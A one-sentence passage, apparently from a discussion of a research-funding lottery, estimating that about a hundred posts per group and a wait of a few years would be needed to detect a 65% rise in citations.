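Citation counts vary so much from post to post that the lottery would probably need around a hundred posts in each group to detect a 65% increase, and the funder would have to wait a few years for the citations.
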